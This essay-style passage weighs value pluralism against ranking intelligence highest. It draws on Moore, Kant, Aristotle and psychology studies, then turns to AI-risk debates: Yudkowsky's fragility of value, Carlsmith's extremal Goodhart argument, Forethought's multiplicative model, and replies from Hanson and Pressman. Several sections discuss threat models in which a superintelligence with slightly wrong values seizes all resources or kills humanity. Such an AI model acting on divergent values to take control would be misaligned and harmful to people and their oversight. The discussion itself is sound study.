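Frankena's list of intrinsic goods gives an idea of how many there might be. In shortened form, it runs:

- life, consciousness, activity, health and strength
- pleasure, happiness and contentment
- truth, knowledge, understanding and wisdom
- beauty and the experience of it
- virtue, and a just distribution of good and bad things
- love, friendship and cooperation
- harmony in one's own life
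- power, achievement, self-expression and freedom
- peace, security, adventure and novelty
- honour and a good reputation

The list doesn't include skill at prediction and planning, although that skill can help people get nearly everything on it. Humour is missing too, unless it counts as a pleasure, and loyalty presumably comes under virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the list also leaves out wild places and animal species, which many people now think have intrinsic value.

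A long list of values doesn't prove pluralism, because people might want everything on it for the sake of one thing. Suppose someone claims that freedom matters only because it makes people happy. A ruler who cared only about happiness would give people some freedom for that reason. But with unlimited power, the ruler could make them happier still by stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains, and would then have no reason to let them be free. Anyone who would regret that loss of freedom values it for more than the happiness it brings.

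Children with friends may learn faster, so someone who cared only about intelligence would have a reason to encourage friendship. But if a machine could become far more intelligent without friends, that reason would disappear. People who would still miss friendship value it for more than its effect on intelligence.

### A universe with one problem-solver

In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of his 1903 book *Principia Ethica*, Moore imagined a thing existing quite alone to judge whether it has value and how much.

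To apply the test to intelligence, imagine a universe that contains only one mind, which solves every problem perfectly. It enjoys nothing, finds nothing beautiful, and has nobody to love. It isn't bored or lonely either, since those feelings would be bad and spoil the comparison. It spends its whole existence proving theorems and working out the most efficient way to stack rocks.

Many people would think this universe no better than one with only the rocks. Moore would probably have agreed, because he thought knowledge has little or no value by itself. Someone who does see some value in the proofs could ask which change would improve the universe most: making the mind twice as clever, letting it enjoy its mathematics, or giving it a companion it was fond of. Anyone who chooses the enjoyment or the companion doesn't rank extra intelligence highest, at least for a mind that already has plenty.

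Plato described a similar choice more than two thousand years earlier. In his dialogue *Philebus*, Socrates asks whether anyone would want a life with complete intelligence, knowledge and memory but no pleasure or pain. The man he is talking to rejects that life, and also rejects a life of constant pleasure without intelligence, which Socrates compares to an oyster's. They agree that a life that combines pleasure and intelligence is better than either.

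Moore explained why mixtures can be so much better with his principle of organic unities, which is that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. One of his examples is Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. A person might hear all the notes and feel nothing, or feel the right emotion without being aware of any music. Neither state seems worth much. If each were worth 1, hearing the symphony and being moved by it might still be worth 50.

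This principle limits what the test can show about intelligence. Something nearly worthless alone can add a great deal to a life that contains other goods. Moore thought this was true of knowledge, which he considered an essential part of the highest goods. The lonely problem-solver is therefore a good argument against the claim that only intelligence matters, but not against the claim that it matters a lot.

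Moore also complained that philosophers who describe an ideal world tend to leave out great goods without showing that the world is better without them. His complaint applies to anyone who prefers a universe of pure intelligence. If they agree that friendship has some value, they need to explain why adding it would make their universe worse. They could answer that friendship uses resources that could go into more intelligence, but that assumes the extra intelligence is worth more than the friendship.

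Moore accepted that the best possible world might contain none of the goods we know and consist entirely of things we can't imagine. A successionist may hope that machines will discover such things. But Moore thought nobody is entitled to say that an unimaginable world would be better than the best we can imagine, or to rule that out, because comparing two things requires having both in mind.

### Whether intelligence comes first because the rest depends on it

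Someone who ranks intelligence highest can reply that friendship, justice, music and nearly everything else people value would not exist without it. Friends have to remember each other and understand each other's feelings, and composers have to know what a chord will sound like.

A thing can be necessary for a good without being good in itself. Every human friendship depends on oxygen, for example, but a universe that contained only oxygen would be worthless. Moore thought that confusing what is necessary for a good with what is good in itself was one of the main causes of mistakes about value.

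Intelligence is more closely connected to friendship than oxygen is. Oxygen only keeps friends alive, and they would lose nothing if a machine could do that without it. Understanding each other is part of friendship itself, so nothing could replace it. But the value of that understanding can depend on the rest of the relationship. A blackmailer may understand his victim as well as any friend could, and that understanding makes the relationship worse.

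Something can also require some intelligence without requiring as much as possible. Friendship requires enough to understand and remember another person, which nearly everyone has. Being better at physics does not make two physicists better friends than two bus drivers. Beyond that level, more intelligence helps mainly as a means, for instance by curing diseases that kill people's friends, and this is a reason to want it only if one already cares about the friends.

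### Talent without a good will

In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), usually called the *Groundwork* in English, Kant starts from the claim that only a good will is good without qualification. Intelligence, wit and judgement are desirable in many ways, he wrote, but they can become "extremely bad and mischievous" in someone whose will is not good. He thought the same about courage, wealth, health and even happiness. He added that a villain's coolness makes him more dangerous and also "more abominable in our eyes".

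Being more dangerous is different from being more abominable. A clever poisoner is more dangerous than a stupid one because she kills more people. Calling her more abominable means saying that her cleverness makes her a worse person, no matter how many people she kills.

Landy, Piazza and Goodwin tested how ordinary people judge such cases in *When It's Bad To Be Friendly and Smart* (2016). In two studies, they found that competence improved impressions of immoral people, but less than it improved impressions of moral people. In the first, 99 students gave their impressions of imaginary people described by two traits, such as "dishonest" and "intelligent". Competence improved impressions of moral people by 1.88 standard deviations and of immoral people by 1.20. In the other, 640 people read stories about characters with good or bad aims. Competence improved impressions of the characters with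 good aims by 1.63 standard deviations and of those with bad aims by only 0.14.

The answers changed when the researchers asked 113 students which traits they would prefer other people to have. The students wanted immoral people to be incompetent. The researchers then told 225 people about a man called Mike and asked how learning more about him would change their impression. When Mike was very immoral, people expected competence to make him seem slightly worse, but the effect was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.073). They expected incompetence to make him seem worse too. In a final study with 250 people, competence did not detectably change impressions of a very dishonest or heartless person, but kindness improved impressions of a dishonest one.

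These results support Kant's point about danger, since people would rather a villain were incompetent. The evidence that competence makes a villain seem a worse person is weak. A 1998 experiment found this effect, but Landy and colleagues point out that its competent villains also succeeded, so participants may have been reacting to the harm the villains did.

Kant's remark is also awkward for pluralists, because if happiness can be bad in a villain, the goods on Frankena's list may be good only under certain conditions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a villain's good health is certainly good for him, but we might deny that it is good that he has it. Pluralists can accept this, and Moore's principle even gives them reason to expect it, because the same part can improve one whole and spoil another.

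### Friendship and the cleverer candidate

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that nobody would choose to live without friends, even if they had all other goods. A few hermits have chosen to, but most people would probably refuse perfect health, great wealth and genius if it meant never having another friend. Aristotle also distinguished friendships based on usefulness, which end when the usefulness does, from those based on pleasure and those in which people care about each other for their own sake.

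Caring about someone for their own sake leads to a puzzle that philosophers call the problem of trading up. Suppose you like Maria because she is clever, funny and kind, and then you meet Ana, who is a little more of each. If those qualities are your reasons for being Maria's friend, you seem to have better reasons for being Ana's, and if you only have time for one of them, you should replace Maria as you would a phone. Hardly anyone thinks you should, and someone who was always ready to switch would be a poor friend.

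In *The Examined Life* (1989), Robert Nozick discussed this problem in romantic love. In his view, lovers form a "we", a shared identity that becomes part of who each of them is. Wanting to leave your partner for someone better would then mean wanting to destroy part of yourself. This explains why a break-up hurts so much, but it is less clear why you shouldn't leave if the new "we" would be better. People sometimes give up part of who they are for something better, as when they emigrate.

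Niko Kolodny argued in "Love as Valuing a Relationship" (2003) that your reason for loving someone is the relationship you have with them, including its history. Ana may be cleverer than Maria, but Maria sat up with you the night your father died, and no amount of intelligence could give Ana that past. Some long relationships, such as those with a bully, give nobody a reason to stay, so Kolodny has to say which ones are worth valuing. Another difficulty is that you seem to care about Maria rather than about your friendship with her. Kolodny replied that you do love Maria, and that your relationship with her makes it appropriate to love her.

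Suppose Ana had read every message you ever sent and knew you as well as your old friend Maria does. Replacing Maria with Ana would then take little effort, but most people still wouldn't want to. This suggests that people don't keep old friends only because getting to know someone new takes years, which is the simpler explanation an economist might offer.

If Nozick or Kolodny is right, people value particular individuals, and a better replacement can't make up for losing one of them. This counts against the idea that nothing is lost when a more intelligent mind replaces a less intelligent one. It is a weaker objection to a future in which machines have their own friends, because someone comparing that future with a human one from the outside has no history with either group, and Kolodny's account gives them no reason to prefer the humans.

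### Loyalty and its dark side

Loyalty extends this attachment to groups and causes. The American philosopher Josiah Royce, in *The Philosophy of Loyalty* (1908), described it as a willing, practical and thorough devotion to a cause, and based his whole account of morality on it. Simon Keller, in *The Limits of Loyalty* (2007), puts more emphasis on taking somebody's side because of a special relationship with them. On either view, a loyal person sticks with a particular family, crew or country without checking whether it is the best available. For example, a football fan who switched to the league leaders every season would not be loyal to any team.

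Loyalty can also do great harm. Police officers have lied to protect violent colleagues, and soldiers have carried out massacres because they would not let their unit down. Piazza, Goodwin and colleagues found in *When a virtue is not a virtue* (2014) that people judge such traits by the goals they serve. A terrorist seemed worse when described as "dedicated" but better when described as "kind". Commitment therefore seems closer to the talents Kant discussed than to kindness.

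Royce knew that people could be loyal to bad causes, so he proposed that everyone should be "loyal to loyalty" by choosing causes that don't destroy other people's loyalties. This rules out joining a gang that breaks up families. But it seems to give the wrong reason, because robbing people is wrong mainly because it harms them, and robbing a man who was loyal to nobody would be just as wrong.

Keller doubts that loyalty is a virtue and argues that friendship can conflict with believing the truth. If a friend invites you to hear her read her poems, being a good friend seems to involve being inclined to think well of them, whatever a neutral critic would expect. Truth is also on Frankena's list, so loyalty to friends can conflict with another good. Pluralists expect such conflicts and can say that loyalty is valuable as long as it doesn't require too much dishonesty or injustice. Its value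 is then conditional, but people who want loyal friends still want more than the favours those friends do for them.

### Humour

Philosophers have several theories of what makes things funny, each of which fits some jokes better than others. Thomas Hobbes thought that people laugh from "sudden glory" when they notice that they are better than someone else, or than they used to be. This fits the way people laugh when a pompous man slips on ice. In the eighteenth century, Francis Hutcheson joked that Hobbes's followers should replace their lapdogs with snails and oysters, which would give them more to feel superior to. Herbert Spencer and Sigmund Freud thought that laughter releases pent-up nervous energy, which fits jokes about sex and death better than it fits puns.

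The most popular theories of humour now start from incongruity, a clash between what we expect and what we get, which Kant and Schopenhauer both emphasised. Incongruity can't be enough by itself, because finding a stranger in your kitchen at night is incongruous but not funny. Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren (2010) suggested that people are amused when something seems wrong and harmless at the same time. When a friend tickles you, they are pretending to attack you and you laugh, but you probably wouldn't laugh if a stranger on a train did it.

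Seeing the incongruity in a joke takes some intelligence, but amusement is a response to the joke, and a mind could be good at predicting laughter without feeling amused. Whether other minds would develop amusement is a separate question from whether it is worth having.

It is hard to say whether humour is good in itself or only for the pleasure it gives. A joke that never amused anybody would be worthless, which suggests that only the pleasure matters. But then a pill that gave you as much pleasure as a year of laughing with friends, while you sat in an empty room, would be just as good as the year, and few people would think so. Moore similarly thought that an enjoyment could be much better or much worse than the bare pleasure it contains. On his view, laughing at a man having a seizure could be much worse than laughing at a good pun, even if both were equally pleasant.

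A fairer comparison would be between the pill and a person alone with a funny book, because a year with friends also includes friendship. The person with the book still seems better off, since she is responding to something that really is funny, but the gap is smaller and some people won't see one. Humour therefore has a weaker claim than friendship to be good in itself. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless write in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that losing humour to machines with other goals would be "tragic in its own right".

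### What people look for in each other

Psychologists have measured how much weight people give to different traits when they judge someone. In *Moral character information predominates in person perception and evaluation*, Goodwin, Piazza and Rozin (2014) had people rate, from 1 to 9, how much each of 170 traits reveals about someone's character and warmth. A group of traits that included loyalty and honesty averaged 7.64 for character, and another that included being funny and playful averaged 7.32 for warmth. A group of abilities that included intelligence scored below 4 for both.

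The researchers then found that when people judged acquaintances and US presidents, purely moral traits such as honesty explained almost eight times as much of the variation in overall impressions as purely sociable ones. In experiments with 12 social roles, from surgeon to shop cashier, moral character mattered more than warmth in nine roles and equally in the other three. Information about character also predicted readers' impressions of people in 235 *New York Times* obituaries better than information about warmth did.

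These studies mainly compared character with warmth, so they provide less evidence about intelligence than their results might suggest. Abilities had little influence on impressions of acquaintances but did affect how people judged presidents, for whom ability presumably matters more.

*The Limits of the Primacy of Morality Hypothesis* (Stasiuk, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, 2023) found that people judge experts mainly by competence. In three experiments, 413 Polish participants read about a financial adviser, a car mechanic or a doctor. The expert either solved a client's problem or made a mistake, and wanted either to help the client or to make money. On a scale from −5 to 5, advisers who arranged the mortgage scored 2.59 overall, while those who got the forms wrong scored −1.61. The expert's motives had no statistically significant effect in any of the three experiments.

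This is useful evidence for someone who ranks intelligence highest, because a superintelligence might seem more like an expert than a friend. But the overall score included whether participants would go to the expert themselves, which partly depends on how useful the expert is. The greedy experts also did what their clients wanted, and people can ignore an expert's motives when they already know that the expert will fix their car. The participants didn't judge any expert who used skill against a client, such as a surgeon who removes a healthy kidney to sell it.

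People also find it hard to judge ability and character separately. In six studies with 1,567 participants, Stellar and Willer (*Unethical and Inept?*, 2018) found that people used information about someone's morality to judge their competence, even though they said the two were unrelated. Stasiuk and colleagues found that morality and competence each influenced judgments of the other, so an expert's success also affected how moral the expert seemed. If the same happens with machines, an impressive AI model may seem more trustworthy than it is.

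### Which traits make someone the same person

Strohminger and Nichols (2014) ran five experiments on which mental changes people think would turn someone into a different person. Participants read about people such as Jim, who could remember nothing from before an accident but otherwise thought and acted as he always had. Participants thought that changes in moral traits, such as honesty and empathy, altered a person's identity more than changes in any other part of the mind. Memory was fairly important, while perception and basic cognition mattered least.

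*Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015) followed this up with real patients. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*, the study recruited 248 people with a relative who had frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Frontotemporal dementia often changes how people behave towards others, Alzheimer's usually affects memory first, and ALS mainly attacks movement. Relatives thought the patients with frontotemporal dementia had changed most. Damage to the moral faculty was the main reason, and memory loss had no measurable effect.

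The basic result seems reliable. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 2014 study, by Feldman and Wong (2025), and records it as successful. But the effect depends on who is judging. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that people who scored higher on a test for mild psychopathic traits gave morality less extra weight, and sometimes none. It also describes research in which changes for the better and for the worse both disrupted identity.

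A trait can be central to who someone is without being valuable. A miser who became generous might seem like a different person, but his family would welcome the change. Still, these studies bear on what people would lose if a cleverer version replaced someone they love. If a drug doubled your sister's intelligence and left her honesty and affection alone, you would probably still recognise her. If it also removed her affection for everyone she knew, you might feel that your sister was gone.

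### The hedonist's reply

Hedonists think that all these goods matter only because of the pleasure they bring. The view goes back at least to Epicurus, and its best-known modern defenders were Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. It has the advantage of explaining the value of many different things by pleasure alone. Friends, jokes and music do give pleasure, and it would be strange to want a friendship that nobody ever enjoyed.

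Moore tried to refute hedonism by imagining a universe containing only one person, who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and the company of admirable people without ever learning that they aren't real. Moore thought this universe much worse than one in which the scenery and the people existed, partly because the admirable people are missing and partly because the false belief itself makes it worse. A hedonist must say that the illusion takes nothing away from the person's life.

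A hedonist can explain why people agree with Moore without accepting his conclusion. In ordinary life, illusions usually end in disappointment, so people learn to distrust them. Moore made his illusion perfect and permanent to avoid this, but that stipulation doesn't remove the habit. In Nozick's better-known version, a machine would give you any experiences you liked, and most people say they wouldn't plug in. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) told students to imagine that they were already in such a machine, many wanted to stay. Some of the resistance to plugging in may therefore come from attachment to the life people already have.

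Hedonism is a serious rival to pluralism, but it doesn't support ranking intelligence highest. For a hedonist, the lonely problem-solver has no value because it enjoys nothing. Mill came closest to combining hedonism with the view that intelligence matters most. He thought some pleasures are better in kind than others, and that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. His evidence was that people who know both intellectual and bodily pleasures prefer not to give up the intellectual ones. But he was still ranking pleasures, so he would not have valued a mind that felt none. Many critics think that if a smaller pleasure can be better than a larger one, something besides pleasure must make it better, which would make Mill a pluralist.

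### Whether any list is arbitrary

Another objection is that Frankena's list looks like a collection of things that educated people in the twentieth century happened to like. Pluralists disagree about what belongs on it. Frankena included freedom, for example, but Moore thought it has no value in itself and that writers who put it in their utopias mistook a means for an end. If nothing explains why friendship is on the list and collecting stamps isn't, someone would be just as justified in adding intelligence at the top.

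Pluralists can answer that every theory of value has to call something good without appealing to a further value. A hedonist has to do this with pleasure, and someone who ranks intelligence highest has to do it with intelligence. The only item on a one-item list needs as much justification as each item on a longer list. A shorter list is simpler, which counts in its favour in physics, but nobody has shown that what is worth wanting must be simple.

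A pluralist can also defend individual items on the list. To test whether stamp-collecting belongs there, we can ask why people enjoy it. They may mention the beauty of the stamps, what they learn about distant countries, or the friends they meet at stamp fairs. Without these, most collectors would see little point in the stamps. Friendship is different, because most people would still want a friend who brought them no practical benefits, such as favours, advice or useful introductions.

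A harder problem for pluralists is how to choose when goods conflict. A hedonist can at least try to add up the pleasure on each side, but a pluralist deciding whether to lie for a friend has no common unit for weighing loyalty against honesty. Pluralists usually say that this takes judgement. That describes how people actually decide, but it gives little guidance to anyone who has to write the decision down as a rule. Someone who ranks intelligence highest has the same problem, because they still have to decide how much skill at physics is worth how much skill at persuasion.

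## How much is lost when one value is missing

A superintelligence might share most of what people care about and lack only one or two items on Frankena's list. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that its world could still be worth almost nothing, though it seems natural to expect a world nearly as good as one people had chosen for themselves. He thinks a good future has to inherit human morals reliably and in detail, along with "metamorals", roughly the standards people use when they revise their morals. The fragility of value is the claim that losing one important part of this inheritance could ruin the rest.

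### Three minds that each lack one thing

Yudkowsky's first example is a mind that has nearly all human values but never gets bored. Such a mind could still be very capable, because it could calculate when trying something new is worthwhile. It finds the best experience it can have and replays it until the end of time. This future would be very good if every repeat were worth as much as the first experience, but if repeats added nothing, the mind would use up a universe for the value of a single experience.

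Another mind wants the feelings that people most enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but none of this has happened. Yudkowsky says that a mind that wanted both the feelings and the real things would produce a good future.

The last mind makes real discoveries but feels nothing, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

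People disagree about how much is missing. A hedonist would see no loss in the first two cases as long as the pleasure lasted. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reports that some of his friends would accept endless repetition of the best experiences, or perfect experiences with no contact with reality. Fewer people defend the case of the unfeeling discoverer, although Carlsmith knows a few who think consciousness matters less than Yudkowsky thinks it does. This case is the closest of the three to a world of highly intelligent machines that feel nothing.

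Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose loss alone would destroy all value, though he writes, "Not every single blow will shatter all value." He also thinks the damage would be permanent. A man who loses his sense of taste remembers enjoying food and goes to a doctor, but a mind that had never disliked repetition would have no reason to want boredom. If that mind controlled everything, nobody else could restore it.

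### Adding goods and multiplying them

How much is lost when one value is missing depends on how the values are combined. Suppose one unit of resources is divided among four goods, such as friendship, knowledge, pleasure and freedom. One way to measure the total value is to take the square root of the amount spent on each good and add the results, so that each extra bit of a good is worth less than the bit before it. Another way is to multiply the four amounts.

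| How the unit is spent | Sum of square roots | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly on all four goods | 2.00 | 0.0039 |
| Evenly on three, nothing on the fourth | 1.73 | 0 |
| All on one good | 1.00 | 0 |
| All on paperclips | 0 | 0 |

If the goods add up, an optimiser that ignores one of them loses about 13% of the value, and one that pursues a single good still achieves half. If they multiply, both optimisers achieve no value. So whether value is fragile depends on how goods combine. Someone who thinks they add up can agree with Yudkowsky about every item on the list and still reject his conclusion. The paperclip maximiser doesn't help decide between the two views, because it produces no value under either.

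Caring too little about something is much less harmful than not caring at all. Suppose an optimiser gives the fourth good half the weight it should have. If it adds square roots, it spends about 8% of its resources on that good and loses only 3% of the total value. If it multiplies, with the good's exponent halved, it spends about 14% and loses 15%. So even on the multiplying view, an optimiser with slightly wrong priorities loses fairly little value, as long as it leaves nothing out.

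Human values probably add in some cases and multiply in others. Someone with no ear for music misses a real good, but that doesn't spoil their friendships. Severe depression, though, can take away much of the value of health, money and friends. Yudkowsky's mind with false feelings and his unfeeling discoverer both look more like multiplication, since each has only one of two parts, and the value of each part seems to depend on the other. Moore's example of hearing Beethoven's Fifth and being moved by it has the same structure. But some goods can multiply without all of them doing so, and the more goods add instead, the less fragile value is.

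### How many things have to go right

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) extends the multiplying view to any number of factors. In its simplest model, each factor gets a random score between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is the product of the scores. Each score averages 0.5, so the average value with *N* factors is 1/2^*N*, or about 0.03 with five factors. In the five-factor case, three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, and only one in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48.

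The value of a future could depend on factors such as how people treat digital minds, how many people there are, how varied their lives are and what they believe wellbeing is. A civilisation could get one of these badly wrong without noticing. For example, it might fill space with blissful machines that have no friends and learn nothing. Nearly everything valuable would be missing from that future if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves. But if only experience matters, a civilisation of striving, artistic people would be wasting its resources.

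The random scores may make the outlook seem worse than it is, because they describe a case where nobody is aiming at a good result. If people or machines aimed at one and scored 0.95 on each of five factors, the value would be 0.77. With 50 such factors it would fall to 0.08, so the outlook depends heavily on how many separate things there are to get right.

These numbers also measure each future against the best that humanity could realistically achieve, and a small fraction of that could still be wonderful. Forethought imagines a hundred billion happy, free people living mostly around the Sun, without war or needless suffering. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to the resources used well, a flourishing civilisation across the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of what is possible. Someone who accepts this should give up the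 happy solar system for a 0.001% chance of a nearly ideal universe and a 99.999% chance of extinction. Most people would refuse that gamble, which suggests they don't value the future in proportion to its size.

Putting an upper limit on value avoids this gamble but can be just as demanding. Suppose we score good and bad things separately, each with the same upper limit, and subtract one from the other. In a very large civilisation the good would be close to its limit, but a tiny fraction of the resources could produce enough bad to cancel much of it. On one natural version, using one unit of resources in 10^22 for something bad is enough to make the future less than half as good as the best one. Scoring the good and bad together is less demanding, though Forethought thinks this approach has serious problems too.

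### Why powerful optimisers make small differences large

A person with slightly odd values usually does little harm, but Carlsmith uses an idea called extremal Goodhart to explain why a superintelligence with slightly odd values might do a lot. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good guide once people start aiming at it. In the extremal version, the measure works in ordinary conditions but fails when someone pushes it far beyond them.

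Suppose a cook wants a drink to taste good, and a drink with *s* spoonfuls of sugar scores 10*s* − *s*² for taste. One spoonful scores 9, three score 21 and five score 25. A helper who had seen only drinks like these might conclude that sweeter is better. With only five spoonfuls available, the helper makes the best possible drink. With a sack of sugar, the helper keeps adding it, and a drink with 20 spoonfuls scores −200. The helper's values are the same in both cases, but their flaw shows only when there is enough sugar to go past five spoonfuls.

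Carlsmith's reconstruction of the general argument goes like this:

1. A machine's values and the true values agree fairly well across a limited range of familiar options.
2. A superintelligence searches a far larger range and picks whatever scores highest by its own values.
3. Out there the agreement breaks down, so the machine's top choice is no better, by the true values, than an option picked at random.
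4. A random arrangement of matter is worth roughly nothing.

Carlsmith says this argument is not airtight, and that people who use it need to say much more about when and why the agreement breaks down. The third step is the doubtful one, because a machine that tries to be helpful and honest but has a slightly wrong idea of honesty might act almost exactly like an honest person in a very wide range of situations.

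The AI researcher Katja Grace doubts that the usual examples show what happens when values are *slightly* wrong. Leaving consciousness out of a description of the good, for example, is a large and specific mistake. Grace compares it to leaving the nostrils off a list of a face's features, which a person might easily do. A machine that learned faces from many examples would probably make smaller errors, and most of the faces it produced would still be recognizable as faces.

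The size of an error also depends on how the machine stores what it has learned. Yudkowsky, whom Carlsmith quotes, has suggested that if an exact description of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, changing a few of them would quickly destroy its value. One wrong byte can stop a computer program from working, but in a photograph where each byte is a dot, it changes only that dot.

Image-recognition systems offer a modest test of the extremal argument. When researchers have searched for the picture that most strongly activates some part of a system, they have often found something like coloured static, as the argument predicts, even when the system was good at recognising ordinary photographs. But newer training methods have made these pictures much more recognisable, so the breakdown is not inevitable. Nobody knows whether a learned idea of a good life would behave more like the older systems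 or the newer ones.

### Whether people are paperclip maximisers to one another

None of the four steps is specific to machines, and Carlsmith points out that if slightly different values lead to worthless outcomes, other people's values would too. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. They support many of the same charities in daily life, but with unlimited power, a classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss and a negative utilitarian would prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might each regard the other's universe as a waste.

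Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander, who compares people's moral views to the train lines around San Francisco. Several lines share the same track for a while, so it doesn't matter which one a passenger takes, but the red and green lines later separate and end on opposite sides of the map. People agree about stealing from the poor because they all formed their moral views on the same ordinary cases, but those cases give very little guidance on what to do with a galaxy.

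The same reasoning also applies to your future self. Your values might change a little if you read a book or fell in love, so the only safe ruler would be you at this moment. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would make a far better universe than a paperclip maximiser would. But someone who uses fragility to argue against machines has to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to humans. They could say that people's values would converge if everyone thought for long enough, but Carlsmith calls that a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

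He suggests that much of the danger comes from imagining that somebody takes over everything. People with different values live together partly because none of them has that much power. Suppose two groups want completely different things, and either could get a value of 2.00 on the square-root measure with all the resources. If they toss a coin for everything, each can expect 1.00. If they divide the resources equally, each gets 1.41 for certain. On this measure, sharing is better than fighting even for groups that think the other's half is worthless.

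Sharing is less attractive to a machine whose satisfaction grows in direct proportion to its resources, because it values half of everything the same as an even chance of getting everything. A much stronger machine could take everything without that risk. Carlsmith accepts this and adds that having many machines is no protection by itself. A world divided between machines that make staples and machines that make drawing pins would have a balance of power but nothing that people want. He concludes that those who care about good things need enough power to protect them, which is much less than control of the universe.

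### Hanson's objection that the argument proves too much

The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar complaint against Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). By his summary, they argue that we can predict very little about what a mind will want once it is powerful from knowing how it was trained, and that most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us. They also argue that joyful and valuable states of mind are rare, so a machine is unlikely to have them.

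Hanson replies that the same reasoning applies to any descendants who change, whether or not they are machines. We could divide all future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them". By this reasoning, since we can't predict what they will want and they will be stronger, we should expect them to kill us and should prevent them from existing. Almost nobody thinks this about their great-great-grandchildren, so Hanson believes the argument has gone wrong somewhere. Hanson had already written in 2012, replying to a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, that their concerns depended little on how artificial our descendants would be.

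A commenter under *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* answers with a comparison to car engines. Most ways of putting iron together don't make a good engine, and random changes to an engine's blueprint will break it, but engineers who know what they are doing can improve it. In the same way, people who love fun can deliberately create others who love it too.

This fits what Yudkowsky wrote in 2009. He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't understand, as long as somebody who cared about such things had shaped it. So Hanson is wrong if he means that Yudkowsky objects to all change. But much of the change in human values has been more like drift than deliberate design. The ancient Romans, for example, did not decide that their descendants should stop enjoying gladiator fights. We think the change was an improvement, but we are judging by the values it produced,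 and many Romans might have been appalled by our values.

A reader of *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk*, a post about a conversation between Grace and Hanson, points out that earlier humans wouldn't have endorsed this kind of drift in values either. That it will happen to human civilisation anyway is a poor reason to be relaxed about machines that might murder everyone within a decade. The reader agrees with Hanson, though, that the worry about drifting values isn't specific to AI, and that AI mainly makes it more urgent by speeding everything up. Hanson doubts that speed matters in itself. He thinks we should measure change by how much happens to the creatures living through it, not by the clock. That may be right for the machines, but the people who have to react to them would still live at human speed.

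Hanson also doubts three of the book's assumptions as he understands them. He thinks joy is probably common among minds, that training gives us some idea of what a mind will want, and that people may have a long time to observe machines and reward the ones that behave well. In a discussion of the essay, the psychologist Falk Lieder supports Hanson's view of training. Lieder thinks the human taste for artificial sweeteners was predictable, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as something nobody could have foreseen. Evolution gave people a sugar detector that checks only a few features, so other things that share those features will set it off. Researchers might be able to predict similar mistakes in AI.

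Erich Grunewald replies that this works for sweeteners but not for poetry, chess, comedy or monastic life, which no one could have worked out from first principles. With Lieder's method, we may be able to predict that a machine will come to want things its designers didn't intend, but not which things. Another participant quotes *The Selfish Machine*, an essay by Maarten Boudry, which compares AI with dogs. Most dogs are friendly because breeders didn't let aggressive ones reproduce, and developers select AI models in much the same way. Because no breed of dog has ever been able to overrule its breeders, the comparison supports Hanson's hope for a long period of correction only while developers are in charge.

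### Pressman's estimate

John David Pressman, who writes as jdp, thinks the picture of AIs as alien minds is out of date. In *jdp reviews iabied*, his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he writes that they relied on "a vast space of minds that doesn't actually exist in practice". His evidence is that different AI models trained on data about the same world tend to learn similar internal concepts. He accepts that this doesn't settle what goals they will have, because two machines with the same concept of a forest can still have opposite plans for it.

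Pressman has therefore also estimated how likely AI successors are to have the traits that Yudkowsky cares about:

| Trait | Probability |
|---|---|
| They are conscious | 0.80 |
| There are several of them | 0.90 |
| They care about each other | 0.99 |
| They get bored | 0.90 |
| They don't just stimulate their own reward systems | 0.80 |
| They keep learning actively | 0.90 |

Multiplying these gives 0.46. Pressman lowers this to about a third because the list is incomplete. He then multiplies the chances of missing each trait and gets 0.0000004 for a future that lacks all six. He treats this as his estimate for the classic paperclip scenario.

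Pressman's reasons are better than his numbers suggest. He argues, for example, that language models easily get stuck repeating a word, so any useful machine will need a way to break out of loops, and that boredom may be a broader version of this. He also admits that the figures are rough. But multiplying them assumes that the traits are independent, and they may not be. A machine that doesn't feel anything may also be less likely to care about others. If the traits were as closely correlated as these probabilities allow, the chance of having all six would rise to 0.80, but the chance of having none would rise to 0.01, which is 25,000 times his figure.

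A more basic objection from readers is that, if goods multiply, a future lacking even one essential trait is worthless. By Pressman's own figures, the chance of that is 54%, not one in millions. A paperclip maximiser could also have every trait on the list. It could be conscious, work loyally with its copies, avoid loops, insist on real paperclips and never stop learning how to make more.

Pressman would answer that value comes in degrees. He guesses that a successor species similar to us in temperament would create a future about 70% as valuable as ours, although he thinks deliberately causing human extinction would be an atrocity. Someone who thinks a future's value is the sum of its separate goods can accept that kind of figure. Yudkowsky's argument requires the traits to depend on each other, so that losing one can destroy most of the value.

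### The forestier forest

A parable from 2026 applies these ideas to people who want to replace humanity with something better. A man is enjoying a walk in the woods when a "Forest Successionist" offers him a much "forestier" forest, whose plastic plants and drones have more of whatever he likes about the real one. The man says he likes real plants because they grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind and have bugs living in them. The successionist promises plastic plants that do all of this even more, and calls him backward for hesitating.

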